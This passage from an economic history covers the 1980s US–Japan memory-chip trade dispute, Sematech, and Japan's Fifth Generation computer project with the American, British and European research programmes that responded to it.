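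These things followed Sputnik, but it is hard to show what would have happened without it, because missile budgets were already climbing and the administration already had a plan for science education. *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023) is one of the few serious attempts to measure the effects of the space program. It uses Soviet capabilities to identify which American industries were likely to receive a windfall of space money, then compares manufacturing growth in places that already specialized in those industries with growth elsewhere. NASA's spending raised output and employment in space-related industries. The effect was about the size economists find for other government spending, so the study did not find in manufacturing the extra boost that enthusiasts expect from research money. It could not capture benefits that reached everyone at once, such as those from weather satellites.

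The effect of the education act is even harder to test, because every state received money at once and the baby boomers, who reached college age in the following decade, would have filled the universities anyway. Eisenhower had doubts about the new arrangement even as he signed it into law. In his January 1961 farewell address, best known for its warning about the "military-industrial complex", he also warned that public policy could become the captive of a "scientific-technological elite".

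## Japanese memory chips in the 1980s

In 1978 American firms supplied about 70 percent of the world's DRAM, the standard type of computer memory chip. By 1986 their share had fallen to about 20 percent, and Japanese firms had 75 percent. For most of those eight years, the American government saw no reason to act.

A DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) chip holds the data a computer is working on. Different makers' chips are nearly interchangeable, so customers choose mainly by price and reliability. A new generation arrives every few years and usually holds four times as much as the last. The 16K chip, which stores about 16,000 bits, came out in 1976, the 64K in 1979 and the 256K in 1982. Once the new chip costs no more per bit than the old one, demand for the old one can vanish within months, so a firm has little time to earn back the cost of its factories.

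*Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin 1996) gives a detailed account of the dispute that followed. Irwin worked on the staff of the White House Council of Economic Advisers in 1986 and 1987. The council's economists doubted the industry's case, and Irwin shares many of their doubts in this history.

### How Japanese firms took the lead

Japanese firms gained most of their market share by building factories during recessions. American chipmakers invested cautiously after the slump of 1974–75 and ran short of capacity when demand surged in 1977. Even IBM, which made memory for its own computers, had to buy some on the open market. Japanese firms met the demand that American firms could not, and by 1979 they had 40 percent of the market for 16K chips. In the next slump they again kept investing while American firms held back, and by the end of 1981 they had 70 percent of the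 market for 64K chips.

From 1978 to 1985, Japanese chipmakers invested about 28 percent of their sales in new plant and equipment, compared with 16 percent for American chipmakers. NEC, Hitachi, Toshiba and Fujitsu were large electronics companies that used many of their own chips. Japanese firms were often affiliated with a bank that owned some of their shares and helped them through bad years, an arrangement that American law prohibited. Most American chipmakers were medium-sized firms that sold little besides chips, and they complained that capital cost them more than it cost their Japanese rivals. The strong dollar of the early 1980s also made their chips expensive abroad.

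Chipmakers etch many chips at once on a round slice of silicon called a wafer, and the yield is the share of those chips that work. If a finished wafer costs $400 and has room for 200 chips, each good chip costs $4.00 at a yield of 50 percent and $2.67 at 75 percent. The manufacturer with the higher yield can therefore charge a third less for the same design. Yields rise with practice, which gives an advantage to whichever firm has made the most chips.

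The best-known evidence of a difference in quality came from an American customer, the computer maker Hewlett-Packard. At the start of the 1980s, its representative told an industry conference that the company had found far fewer defects in Japanese 16K chips than in American ones. American producers heatedly denied this, but the industry later acknowledged it. Meanwhile, buyers moved long-term contracts to Japanese suppliers.

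Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) helped too, though probably less than many Americans believed. Its Very Large Scale Integration program gave the main chipmakers $200 million and interest-free loans between 1976 and 1979, and the companies set up joint laboratories for basic research on manufacturing and circuit design. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American trade group, estimated total Japanese state aid from 1976 to 1982 at between $507 million and $2 billion. But according to Irwin, the American government spent ten times as much as Japan's on semiconductor research in 1986. Most of the American money was for defense, so it may have done little to make ordinary memory chips cheaper.

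| Date | Market | American share | Japanese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | All DRAMs | 70% | Under 30% |
| 1979 | 16K DRAMs | | 40% |
| End of 1981 | 64K DRAMs | | 70% |
| 1986 | All DRAMs | 20% | 75% |
| Late 1970s | All chips | Over 60% | Under 30% |
| Mid-1985 | All chips | About 45% | About 45% |

Estimates of these shares differ. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, put the American share of the DRAM market in 1986 at only 5 percent. Many counts cover only merchant firms, which sell their chips to others. They leave out IBM, which was by far the world's largest chipmaker in the mid-1980s and used its chips itself. The merchant figures therefore understate how much ability to make memory the United States kept.

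### How a gradual change came to feel sudden

American chipmakers founded the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) in 1977, partly because of Japanese competition. When executives went to Washington to warn that the Japanese were coming, President Jimmy Carter's trade representative, Robert Strauss, reportedly replied, "So?" In 1979 the International Trade Commission (ITC), a federal agency that investigates imports, concluded that the American industry could keep its lead.

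American chip executives appealed to the government again in 1981, after chip prices had fallen and Japanese firms had captured the market for 64K memory chips. William Brock, President Ronald Reagan's trade representative, advised them not to file a formal complaint because the case looked weak. American firms still had about twice Japan's share of the world market for all chips, and the industry seemed financially sound. When demand recovered in 1983, executives went back to filling orders and stopped pressing the government.

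The price of a 64K DRAM fell from about $3.00 in early 1984 to $0.75 by mid-1985, and the price of a 256K DRAM fell from $31 to $3. The DRAM market shrank by about 60 percent in 1985. Intel, which had sold the first commercially successful DRAM, left the business that year. AMD, Motorola and National Semiconductor did too, and Mostek went bankrupt. Fifteen American firms had once made the 4K chip, but after 1985 only Texas Instruments and Micron Technology, a small company in Boise, Idaho, still made DRAMs for the open market. Kaufman calls this "the alarm of 1985" in *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement*.

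A federal working group calculated that weaker demand caused three-quarters of the fall in American chipmakers' revenue in 1985 and lost market share caused a quarter. In the 64K case, a dissenting ITC commissioner pointed out that Japanese imports had fallen from 29.3 percent of American consumption in 1983 to 13.5 percent in 1985. Japanese firms were also losing money and laying off workers. The underlying shift toward Japanese producers had happened years earlier, but American firms could tolerate it until the recession made their remaining DRAM business unprofitable.

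Washington was also more receptive in 1985 than in 1982. The trade deficit had grown, Congress was threatening to pass its own trade bill, and the administration wanted a visible dispute over access to Japan's market. A 1984 law sought by the SIA had already widened the government's power to retaliate against unfair trade practices. As with the education act after Sputnik, the alarm opened a policy window, this time for proposals that an industry had prepared. Robert Noyce, Intel's chairman and a co-inventor of the integrated circuit, reportedly spent a fifth of his time in Washington in the early 1980s. Bown contrasts the chipmakers' leading role in this dispute with their reluctance in the later trade war with China in *How the United States Marched the Semiconductor Industry into Its Trade War*.

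### The dumping cases

On June 14, 1985, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) petitioned the U.S. government to act against barriers that it said kept American chips out of Japan. American firms had 83 percent of chip sales at home and 55 percent in Europe, but only 11 percent in Japan. The SIA identified few current Japanese government practices that restricted imports. Japan had removed its formal quotas in 1975, and much of the SIA's case concerned the structure of the Japanese market, where the largest buyers of chips were also the largest makers.

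Individual companies then brought complaints of dumping, which in American law means selling an import below its "fair value". The Commerce Department can use the price in the exporter's home market as the fair value or calculate one from production costs plus a required profit. The dumping margin is the gap between the fair value and the actual price, as a percentage of the actual price.

| Chips | Who began the case | Dumping margins |
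|---|---|---|
| 64K DRAMs | Micron, June 1985 | 12% to 35%, average 21% |
| EPROMs, which keep data without power | Intel, AMD and National Semiconductor, September 1985 | 22% to 188% |
| 256K and larger DRAMs | Commerce Department, December 1985 | 20% to 109%, average 40% |

The U.S. government opened its own dumping case against chips for the first time. Clyde Prestowitz, the Commerce Department official who proposed the case, wrote that negotiators needed "shock treatment" to gain leverage over Japan.

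These margins are poor evidence that Japanese firms were selling at a loss to destroy their rivals. Once a chip factory exists, making one more chip costs very little, so in a slump any producer is tempted to run at full capacity and accept whatever price it can get. Costs also fall as yields rise with experience. A firm that expects its costs to halve within a year may reasonably set today's price close to next year's cost, a practice called forward pricing. Only one Japanese firm gave Commerce verifiable profit figures for early 1985, and it had earned more than the 8 percent minimum profit that the law builds into fair value.

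A later case shows how uncertain dumping margins can be. In 1992 Micron accused South Korean firms of dumping, and the US Commerce Department used Micron's information to calculate a preliminary margin of 87.4 percent for Samsung. After Samsung supplied its cost data, the margin fell to 0.74 percent.

Japanese companies could keep producing and investing through losses that their American rivals could not survive, and the extra output pushed prices down everywhere. Dumping law was not designed to address this difference in financial strength.

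### The 1986 agreement

American negotiators had considerable leverage. The dumping duties would become permanent unless Japan reached a settlement by the end of July 1986. In May, the House of Representatives had voted 408 to 5 to recommend retaliation if the talks failed. SIA representatives often sat in a room next to the negotiations, ready to advise on what the industry would accept. The two sides settled shortly before midnight on July 30 and signed the US–Japan Semiconductor Agreement on September 2.

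The agreement replaced the dumping duties with price floors. Japanese firms reported their costs every three months, and the Commerce Department used those costs to set a minimum American price for each company, so an efficient firm could charge less than an inefficient one. Japan also agreed to monitor export prices in other countries, because floors in the United States alone would have made chips more expensive there than abroad and encouraged computer makers to leave.

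The other main subject was American sales in Japan. In the public text, Japan promised only to encourage them. In a secret side letter, it recognized the American industry's "expectation" that foreign firms would have slightly more than 20 percent of the Japanese market within five years, and said it considered this possible. Americans treated this as a commitment, but Japan denied that it was one. The Financial Times published part of the letter before the negotiators had finished.

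Tech Monitor printed the SIA's argument that the agreement would not affect prices as long as importers charged more than their costs. But Commerce had set the first price floors using old production data, and by late September the American price of a 256K DRAM had nearly doubled. Computer makers had assumed that the high dumping margins were a bargaining tactic. Chips remained cheaper in Asia, and stories spread of traders flying them to Canada or Mexico and driving them across the border. A car trunk could hold about 25,000 chips, so a price difference of $2 per chip made the trip worth tens of thousands of dollars.

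MITI could not directly raise prices around the world, so it pressed companies to make fewer chips. In February 1987 it recommended a 10 percent cut in output. The SIA then accused it of creating artificial shortages, although restricting supply was the obvious way to do what the SIA had asked. The European Community also objected to the arrangement. In 1988 a panel of the GATT, which then set world trade rules, found that Japan's monitoring of prices on exports to other countries broke those rules.

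### Tariffs, a military warning and the Fairchild sale

American officials decided within months that Japan was not complying with the agreement. The foreign share of Japan's chip market had risen only from 8.5 percent before the agreement to 8.6 percent in late 1986. Officials also believed that Japanese firms were still selling cheaply in other countries. In March 1987 the CIA lured sales agents of Oki Electric, a Japanese chipmaker, into selling DRAMs in Hong Kong below the agreed price, and American officials showed the invoices to Japanese negotiators.

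On April 17, 1987, Reagan imposed 100 percent tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese laptops, desktop computers, televisions and power tools. It was the largest American trade retaliation against Japan since the Second World War. The administration attributed $135 million of the total to dumping in other countries and $165 million to the lack of progress on sales in Japan. The tariffs did not cover chips, because American computer makers needed them. The administration had lifted the dumping tariffs by November, after MITI's controls had raised prices, but the rest stayed until 1991. Some MITI officials were reportedly pleased, because the tariffs gave Japanese firms a reason to follow the ministry's instructions.

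The military argument for helping the industry grew stronger in the same months. In February 1987 the Defense Science Board warned that American weapons depended on superior electronics, which depended on leadership in chips. It argued that a country could keep that leadership only by manufacturing in high volume for commercial customers, and that the United States was losing those customers. The military had bought about half of American chip output in the early 1960s but only 10 percent by 1981, so it could no longer support the industry alone. But the Pentagon was divided, and some officials welcomed cheap parts from Japan, an important ally. The National Security Council opposed any trade action against Japan.

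In 1986 Fujitsu agreed to buy most of Fairchild Semiconductor, one of Silicon Valley's founding companies. The secretaries of commerce and defense objected that the sale would make the military dependent on a foreign supplier. Fairchild already belonged to Schlumberger, a French-controlled company, so their concern was specifically about Japan. The government had no clear legal power to stop the purchase, but Fujitsu withdrew in March 1987 under political pressure. National Semiconductor bought Fairchild later that year. In 1988 Congress passed the Exon–Florio amendment, which is still in force and gives presidents the power to block foreign takeovers that threaten national security.

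### Sematech

The government's main attempt to improve American manufacturing was Sematech, a research consortium that fourteen American firms founded in August 1987. ARPA, which the Pentagon had created after Sputnik, paid up to $100 million of its annual budget of about $200 million. Members contributed 1 percent of their chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. They supplied more than half of the 400 technical staff at Sematech's plant in Austin, Texas. Sematech could not sell chips. It tested manufacturing equipment, shared what it learned with members, and later gave grants to American equipment makers. It rejected an application from Hitachi's American subsidiary.

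Economists could justify the subsidy if Sematech led firms to do research that they would otherwise have avoided because rivals could copy the results. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) calls this the "commitment" hypothesis, which predicts that members would spend more on research. Under the paper's "sharing" hypothesis, members would spend less because they pooled work they had been duplicating. This would not justify a subsidy, since firms that save money by cooperating have a good reason to pay for it themselves.

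To compare the hypotheses, Irwin and Klenow used accounts from 71 American chip firms between 1970 and 1993. Their regression predicts each firm's research spending as a percentage of its sales, based on its spending the year before, its age, permanent differences between firms, and conditions that affected every firm in a given year. It also includes membership in Sematech, which lowered this percentage by 1.0 to 1.8 points, depending on the period and method. The members in the sample had sales of $20.7 billion in 1991, so a cut of 1.4 points equaled about $300 million a year, or 9 percent of research spending across the sample.

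Members' research spending rose from an average of 10.5 percent of sales before 1988 to 11.4 percent afterwards, while the average for other firms rose from 7.4 to 11.3 percent. The $300 million is an estimate of how much more members would have spent without Sematech, based on a comparison with other firms. If Sematech frightened outsiders into doing more research, the comparison would show a cut even if members had changed nothing. The sample includes only six of the fourteen founders and leaves out IBM, Motorola and AT&T, whose main business was not chips. The result did not depend on Intel alone, and it was similar when the economists measured research against assets rather than sales.

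The findings on profits, investment and productivity are weaker. Compared with other firms, members' profits rose by 5 to 7 percentage points as a share of sales, but by only 2 to 5 points as a share of assets. The rise as a share of sales is several times larger than the research savings could explain, so members probably also benefited from something else, such as the products they sold. The effect on investment was too small to distinguish from chance, and productivity varied too much from year to year to reveal any effect.

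Sematech's members were mostly satisfied. Intel believed that better yields and efficiency had saved it $200 million to $300 million, for contributions of about $17 million a year. Some smaller firms said they could not afford to join, and Micron, LSI Logic and Harris left in 1992 and 1993 because they disliked the move toward grants for equipment makers. Nobody has a good estimate of the return to the public. Irwin and Klenow did not attempt one, and another evaluation, described in the National Research Council's *Securing the Future* (2003) and limited to work completed by April 1993, did not include one.

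### Who gained from the trade measures

After the agreement, the price of a 256K DRAM rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988, although memory prices normally fall quickly. The price floors and output cuts were only part of the cause, because demand for computers was also booming. EPROMs had price floors too, but their prices did not rise in the same way. American firms had never left the EPROM market, so Japanese firms had less power over prices there. In DRAMs, restricting Japanese output meant restricting most of the world's supply.

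Japanese producers gained the most from the price floor. Market analysts estimated that these firms made $1.2 billion in profit from one-megabit DRAMs in 1988 alone. Baldwin (1994) calculates in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* that about 90 percent of the memory producers whose profits the floor protected were Japanese. The floor did not apply within Japan, so Japanese computer makers paid less for memory than their foreign competitors. Baldwin concludes that the floor harmed American industry more than Japanese industry.

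Texas Instruments and Micron also gained. DRAMs provided as much as 60 percent of Texas Instruments' profits in 1988, and Micron's sales grew sixfold between 1986 and 1988. But the two firms employed only about 13,000 people in DRAM work. Irwin cites a rough estimate that the agreement eliminated one job in computer manufacturing for every job it saved in DRAMs. According to another estimate, American producers gained $260 million, foreign producers gained $835 million and American buyers lost $1.2 billion.

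Hughes, Lenway and Rayburn's (1997) event study, *Stock Price Effects of U.S. Trade Policy Responses to Japanese Trading Practices*, covered announcements from the SIA's petition in June 1985 to the 1986 agreement and found that investors expected both American chipmakers and American chip buyers to benefit. An earlier version of the study found significant positive abnormal returns for American merchant chipmakers on several key dates in 1986 and 1987.

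The rise in chip users' share prices is hard to reconcile with the increase in chip prices in 1988. Investors may have been relieved that a settlement would replace dumping duties of up to 188 percent, or hoped that Japan would open its market to other American electronics. Like the computer makers, they may also have underestimated the effect of the price floors. Shares in large Japanese electronics firms also rose in response to the agreement, which suggests that some investors expected limits on output to raise Japanese profits.

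In 1989 the heads of IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem formed a group to lobby against the price floors, using methods modeled on the SIA's. The two groups worked out a compromise, and the 1991 agreement dropped the price floors and put the 20 percent figure in the public text. Foreign firms reached 20.2 percent of the Japanese market in the last quarter of 1992. Pressure from MITI and greater American sales efforts probably explain much of the gradual rise, but a weak Japanese economy helped at the end. By mid-1993 the share had dropped to nearly 18 percent.

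### Why the American industry recovered

American firms regained the lead in worldwide chip sales in the early 1990s, mostly without returning to DRAMs. Memory chip sales grew by almost 15 percent a year from 1984 to 1988 but by about 7 percent a year from 1988 to 1992, when sales of microprocessors and related chips grew by more than 20 percent a year. A processor's value lies largely in its design, and software written for one design may not run on another, so its maker can charge more than the maker of an interchangeable memory chip.

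The Wilson Quarterly's *Semiconductor Jujitsu* summarizes an influential account of the recovery, *Reversal of Fortune?* (1998) by Jeffrey Macher, David Mowery and David Hodges. In 1989 a Massachusetts Institute of Technology commission called the American chip industry too "fragmented", and many experts agreed. But this fragmentation later helped the industry recover, because small specialized firms were well suited to designing many different chips for particular uses. They had been at a disadvantage when success depended on building huge memory plants.

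South Korea did more than the United States to end Japan's dominance in DRAMs. The 1986 agreement did not cover Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai, and the high prices it encouraged made it easier for them to enter the market. By the early 1990s, Samsung had overtaken Toshiba as the largest DRAM producer. Korean competition lowered Japan's share of the world chip market and gave American computer makers another source of memory, but it cannot explain why American firms sold more processors.

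Japan's economy stagnated after its stock and property bubble burst in the early 1990s. Its chipmakers had gained ground by investing through recessions with their banks' support, which became harder once the banks themselves were in trouble. Japan's slump came too late to explain the start of the American recovery. American merchant chipmakers' share of the world market had stopped falling in the mid-1980s, and their profits began to recover in 1988.

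American factories also improved, and Sematech deserves some credit, especially for its work on equipment and yields. But it is a weak explanation for the first gains, because it was founded only in August 1987 and research usually takes at least a year to affect productivity. The dollar had also fallen sharply since 1985, which made American chips cheaper abroad.

The shift toward chips with valuable designs is the best single explanation for the American industry's recovery. Better manufacturing and a weaker dollar also helped American firms, while Korean competition and the slump held back Japanese ones. *The Tunnel at the End of the Light*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that federal intervention "rescued" the American industry in the 1980s. This is plausible for Micron, which might not have survived without higher DRAM prices and is now the only large American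 DRAM maker. It is less plausible for the industry as a whole, because most of the growth came from processors and other logic chips, which had no price floors, and most of the firms that had left DRAMs never returned.

### Where the alarm went wrong

The alarm over DRAMs was justified because Japan's lead, unlike the missile gap, was real. The Semiconductor Industry Association noticed the shift before the government did, and nearly every American merchant producer had left the DRAM market by the time the U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement was signed in 1986. But the lead was less durable than people expected. NEC and Hitachi combined their DRAM businesses in 1999 to form Elpida, which went bankrupt in 2012, and Micron bought it the following year.

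Langlois and Steinmueller (1999) describe a widespread fear that losing leadership in chips would set off a wider collapse in American electronics. DRAMs made up only 7 percent of American chip purchases in 1985, so this fear depended on the belief that firms needed to make memory to learn how to make other chips. This belief was reasonable at the time, because DRAMs were simple, sold in huge numbers and were often the first product of each new manufacturing process. But Intel went on to improve its manufacturing by making processors, and American computer makers could buy memory from several countries.

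The price floors did little to change Japan's advantages in investment and quality. Sematech was better targeted because it worked on manufacturing, though the evidence does not show that it needed public money. Cheap Japanese chips also arguably benefited American buyers, even if subsidies helped lower their prices. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) argues that subsidies can have positive effects worldwide in industries whose benefits cross borders.

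In June 1989, after the shortage, Intel, Hewlett-Packard and several other American companies backed U.S. Memories, a joint venture to make DRAMs in the United States. Backers had to commit to buying some of its output, so the venture tested how much American companies valued a domestic supply of memory. Apple and Sun Microsystems, both major buyers of memory, would not make that commitment, and too few investors came forward. The venture collapsed in January 1990 before it had made a chip.

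## Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, 1981 to 1992

In October 1981 MITI, Japan's industry ministry, told an international conference in Tokyo that it intended to build a new kind of computer within about ten years. The machines would reason from large stores of knowledge and understand ordinary language. Other governments spent large sums in response to the plan, although no such machine existed yet. By contrast, Sputnik was already in orbit and Japanese memory chips were already in American computers when Americans became alarmed about them. The plan seemed believable because Japanese firms had just captured most of the market for 64K DRAM memory chips.

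### What MITI proposed

The project's name came from the practice of grouping computers into generations by the parts inside them. The first generation used vacuum tubes, the second used transistors, the third used integrated circuits, and the fourth used chips that held far more components. In 1979 MITI set up a committee to decide what should come next, which met well over a hundred times. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reproduces an account by Koichi Furukawa of Keio University, who recalled that Japan wanted to stop catching up with foreign technology and contribute some of its own. The committee chose to combine logic programming with parallel processing, in which many processors work on one problem at once.

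In logic programming, the programmer states facts and rules and then asks a question, which the computer answers by searching for a proof. In most other languages, the programmer writes out the steps the computer should take. Suppose a logic program contains the facts that Ana is Ben's parent and Ben is Cara's parent, and the rule that X is Z's grandparent if X is the parent of some Y and Y is the parent of Z. If someone asks for Cara's grandparent, the computer puts Cara in place of Z and finds that Ben fits as Y and Ana as X. Each such use of a rule is one logical inference. The committee wanted a prototype with about 1,000 processors that could make between 100 million and 1 billion inferences a second.

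Much AI research at the time focused on expert systems, programs that apply hundreds of rules collected from human specialists, such as a doctor's rules for diagnosing infections. Logic programming suited these programs well, and it looked easy to divide among processors because a computer can try many rules at once.

In 1982 MITI and private companies founded the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) to run the project. The project spent about 8 billion yen on basic technology in its first three years and 22 billion on partial systems in the next four. The last stage, building the full prototype, cost about 25 billion yen and took four years instead of the planned three. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the total at 54.15 billion yen, or $417 million. The project had no guaranteed budget in 1981 because MITI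 had to negotiate funding with the Ministry of Finance each year.

### The alarm in Washington

*The Fifth Generation*, a 1983 book by Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck, argued that Japan was about to take over artificial intelligence, which Americans had invented. Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor and a pioneer of expert systems, repeated the warning to Congress. Many computer scientists thought he was exaggerating, but legislators believed him, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002). He had an interest in the response he recommended to Congress, which included a role for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA, known as ARPA until 1972). DARPA had long funded his research, and two expert-system companies he had co-founded, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, later won DARPA contracts.

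In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, complained that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat. The agency was asking for $50 million to start a new computing program, and he urged it to spend substantially more.

Robert Cooper, the director of DARPA, and Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office, went to Japan and concluded that it was far behind the United States in AI and had chosen the wrong technical path. Cooper presented Japan as a threat anyway. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he said later, and he admitted that he had made the trip to gather material for the argument. Kahn's main concern was that American universities had been short of money for computer research since the mid-1970s. He had suggested a large program in the fall of 1981, just as MITI was unveiling its own, and the alarm over Japan helped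 him get it.

DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's history, argued with them over who would control the findings, and withdrew funding before they had finished. They had better access to DARPA's people and papers than outsiders did, and little reason to flatter the agency.

### The programs that followed

| Program | Period | Cost | Main aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, Japan | 1982–1993 | $417 million | Parallel computers for logic programming |
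| Strategic Computing Initiative, US | 1983–1993 | $1 billion | Chips, parallel computers and AI for military use |
| MCC, US companies | From 1983 | $300 million in eight years | Chip packaging, computer-aided design, software, new computer designs |
| Alvey Programme, Britain | 1983–1988 | £350 million | Expert systems, software engineering, chips, user interfaces |
| ESPRIT, European Community (first phase) | 1984–1988 | About 1.5 billion ECU | Chips, software, advanced computing, office and factory systems |

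The Strategic Computing Initiative cost more than twice as much as the Japanese project that helped justify it, and DARPA spent the money on top of its existing computing budget. Kahn wanted to support promising research and see where it led, but Cooper thought Congress and the armed forces would pay only for products. DARPA therefore promised three: a vehicle that could drive itself cross-country, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle.

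William Norris, chairman of the computer maker Control Data, called a meeting of eighteen industry leaders in early 1982 that led to the creation of the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). Its member companies paid for joint research and shared the results. IBM and AT&T declined to join, possibly because both had recently faced antitrust investigations. In 1984 Congress reduced the potential antitrust damages for joint research ventures by two-thirds, and companies had registered more than 173 such ventures by 1991.

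Japan invited Britain to take part in the Fifth Generation project, and a British delegation attended the 1981 conference. At the computer industry's request, the government then set up a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom. When ministers accepted its report in April 1983, they cited the industry's "mounting concern" about foreign competition, according to Hansard (1983), the record of Parliament. The resulting program paid companies and universities to do joint research long before any product was developed. Keliher (1987), in *Policy-making in information technology*, asks why Margaret Thatcher's government, which opposed picking winners, funded a program built around a few chosen technologies.

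ESPRIT, the European Strategic Programme on Research in Information Technology, worked similarly across national borders. The European Community paid about half its cost, and the participants paid the rest. Étienne Davignon, the European commissioner for industry, had begun pressing Europe's electronics firms to cooperate before the Tokyo conference, so the Fifth Generation project probably strengthened the case for ESPRIT rather than creating it.

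### Why the Japanese machines did not sell

By June 1992 ICOT had working parallel computers with about 1,000 processors in total. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* called them the most powerful in the world for symbol processing, which means manipulating words and rules rather than numbers. But according to Uchida's *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* (1994), a committee that MITI appointed to assess the results found them too far from the market's needs for companies to turn into products within a few years. MITI released the software free of charge.

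The main commercial problem was that ordinary processors improved faster than ICOT's special ones. Furukawa expected a single circuit board to make about 20 million inferences a second by 2000, 100 times as many as one of ICOT's. This implies that each ICOT board, which held one processor, made about 200,000 a second. A thousand of them would reach 200 million, within the range the committee had set in 1981. But in November 1993 ICOT released a version of its software for ordinary computers, and it made 3.7 million inferences a second on a machine with a commercial processor from the American firm DEC. If the two figures come from similar tests, the DEC processor was about eighteen times as fast as one of ICOT's.

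Until that release, ICOT's main programs ran only on its own machines, which few people had. Ehud Shapiro, an Israeli computer scientist whose work had influenced ICOT's programming language, attended a workshop of foreign evaluators in 1992. In *Report*, Shapiro (1992) recalls that some of them called the heavy spending on hardware a mistake. These critics were friendly, and he jokingly described them as the "Logic Programming Mafia" and their speeches as a campaign to persuade MITI to keep ICOT open.

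Programs in Prolog, the standard logic programming language, were hard to divide among processors because Prolog tries one rule at a time and goes back to try another if the first leads nowhere. ICOT therefore designed a language called KL1, in which the computer commits to one rule whose conditions hold and drops the alternatives. This made parallel programs practical, but programmers lost the automatic search through every possibility that had made Prolog attractive for AI. Shapiro concluded that ICOT had shown that its approach was practical but had not shown that it was better than others. He blamed this partly on ICOT's test applications, which researchers had written without customers who needed them.

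AI researchers were also losing interest in hand-written rules. Expert systems worked in narrow fields, but specialists had to supply every rule, and the programs failed on cases nobody had foreseen. The main progress in language and vision later came from programs that learn from large amounts of data. ICOT built an experimental system for understanding language, but nothing that could converse freely.

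In June 1992, the New York Times noted that the project's technical path had seemed wise in 1982, but argued that Japan's ability to stick to a long-term plan, usually a strength, had become a liability (reproduced in Watkins, *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*). ICOT changed course within its plan, replacing Prolog and redesigning its machines several times, but it kept its own hardware until the main project was over.

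### What ICOT left behind

ICOT's best results were in parallel software. Its program for proving theorems sped up almost in proportion to the number of processors. This is hard to achieve because nobody can predict which lines of reasoning will be long, so the software has to keep moving work from busy processors to idle ones. A later version settled some open problems in algebra.

The project also trained people. In fiscal 1991 ICOT had 90 researchers, most on loan from companies, and about 500 others worked on the project at subcontractors. Companies usually called their researchers back after a few years and sent younger ones. Around 30 people from the project moved to major universities between 1991 and 1993. The New York Times estimated that the project had trained hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers in advanced computer science.

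In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) thought the project's economic impact so far was "probably close to zero". He rejected this as a test of basic research and expected the eventual impact to be enormous. More than three decades later, logic programming is still a specialty. Parallel computing became universal, as ICOT had predicted, but mostly through ordinary processors and graphics chips programmed in other languages.

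### What the foreign programs produced

Strategic Computing did not produce the machine intelligence it had promised either. DARPA canceled the self-driving vehicle and the pilot's assistant, although research on both yielded useful parts. The battle management project succeeded, and the Navy put two of the project's planning systems into regular use. Work on speech recognition and on understanding ordinary language met or exceeded the goals set in 1983. Expert systems and computer vision, which had looked the most promising, were the greatest disappointments. Cooper and Kahn's plan relied on expert systems running on parallel computers, as Japan's did, although they had thought Japan was taking the wrong approach.

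DARPA also helped make large parallel computers practical. In the late 1980s it shifted its computing money from machine intelligence to fast scientific computing. Its favorite supplier, Thinking Machines, filed for bankruptcy in 1994, a year after congressional investigators criticized the agency for favoring that company and Intel. Strategic Computing ended in June 1993 with almost no public notice. Roland and Shiman judge that the program failed as a coordinated effort, because researchers could not connect parts that did not yet exist, but probably spent its money as well as any government research program.

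MCC lasted longer, but its members never got the lead over Japan they had hoped for. Its best-known project, Cyc, was an attempt to give computers common sense by writing down millions of everyday facts. Cyc moved to a separate company in the mid-1990s, and the members voted to dissolve the consortium in 2000.

In *Look Back in Alvey*, Brian Oakley, who directed the Alvey Programme from 1983 to 1987, credits it with a pool of skilled technologists and better cooperation between companies and universities. He concedes that it had not yet led to many successful products, and blames high interest rates, which discouraged British firms from investing in new ones. He may be right, but this explanation also conveniently puts the blame outside the program he ran. Alvey's planners knew that they were funding work far from the market, and had no plan for turning the results into products. A committee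 of officials, industrialists and academics later proposed spending another $1.5 billion, almost half of it on applications, as Stansell reported in *U.K. Panel Seeks $1.5 Billion to Extend Alvey Computer Project*.

The British government commissioned a book-length review of the Alvey program, Guy's *Evaluation of the Alvey programme for advanced information technology* (1991). Congress never asked for a full accounting of Strategic Computing. ESPRIT continued through further phases until 1998. Like Alvey, it left European firms and universities more used to working together, but European computer makers kept losing ground to American ones.

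### Were the responses worthwhile anyway?

The research may have been worth paying for even though the Japanese threat never materialized. DARPA's money equipped university laboratories and funded a service that had chips manufactured from designs by students and professors. The planning program DART helped the American military organize transport in the 1991 Gulf War, and Roland and Shiman report a claim that it alone justified everything Strategic Computing had spent on AI. The American lead over Japan in AI and software also grew during the decade. But many companies and other programs contributed to that lead, and Japan had chosen an unpromising path before the United States responded.

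The responses to the Fifth Generation project are harder to defend as precautions than the American response to the Soviet Union in 1957. Americans could not count Soviet missiles then, so they had some reason to prepare for the worst. ICOT, the Japanese project's research institute, invited foreign researchers in, published its interim results and held international conferences, so other governments could have started small and watched its progress. Legislators did have one good reason to distrust experts' reassurances, since the International Trade Commission's reassurance about chips in 1979 had proved wrong.

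The money could also have gone to other research. Although DARPA had built the forerunner of the internet, it kept computer networking out of Strategic Computing for most of the 1980s. Bowen, in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, points out that Tim Berners-Lee developed the early World Wide Web with almost no funding, and wonders what the program might have achieved if it had funded networks instead of AI.

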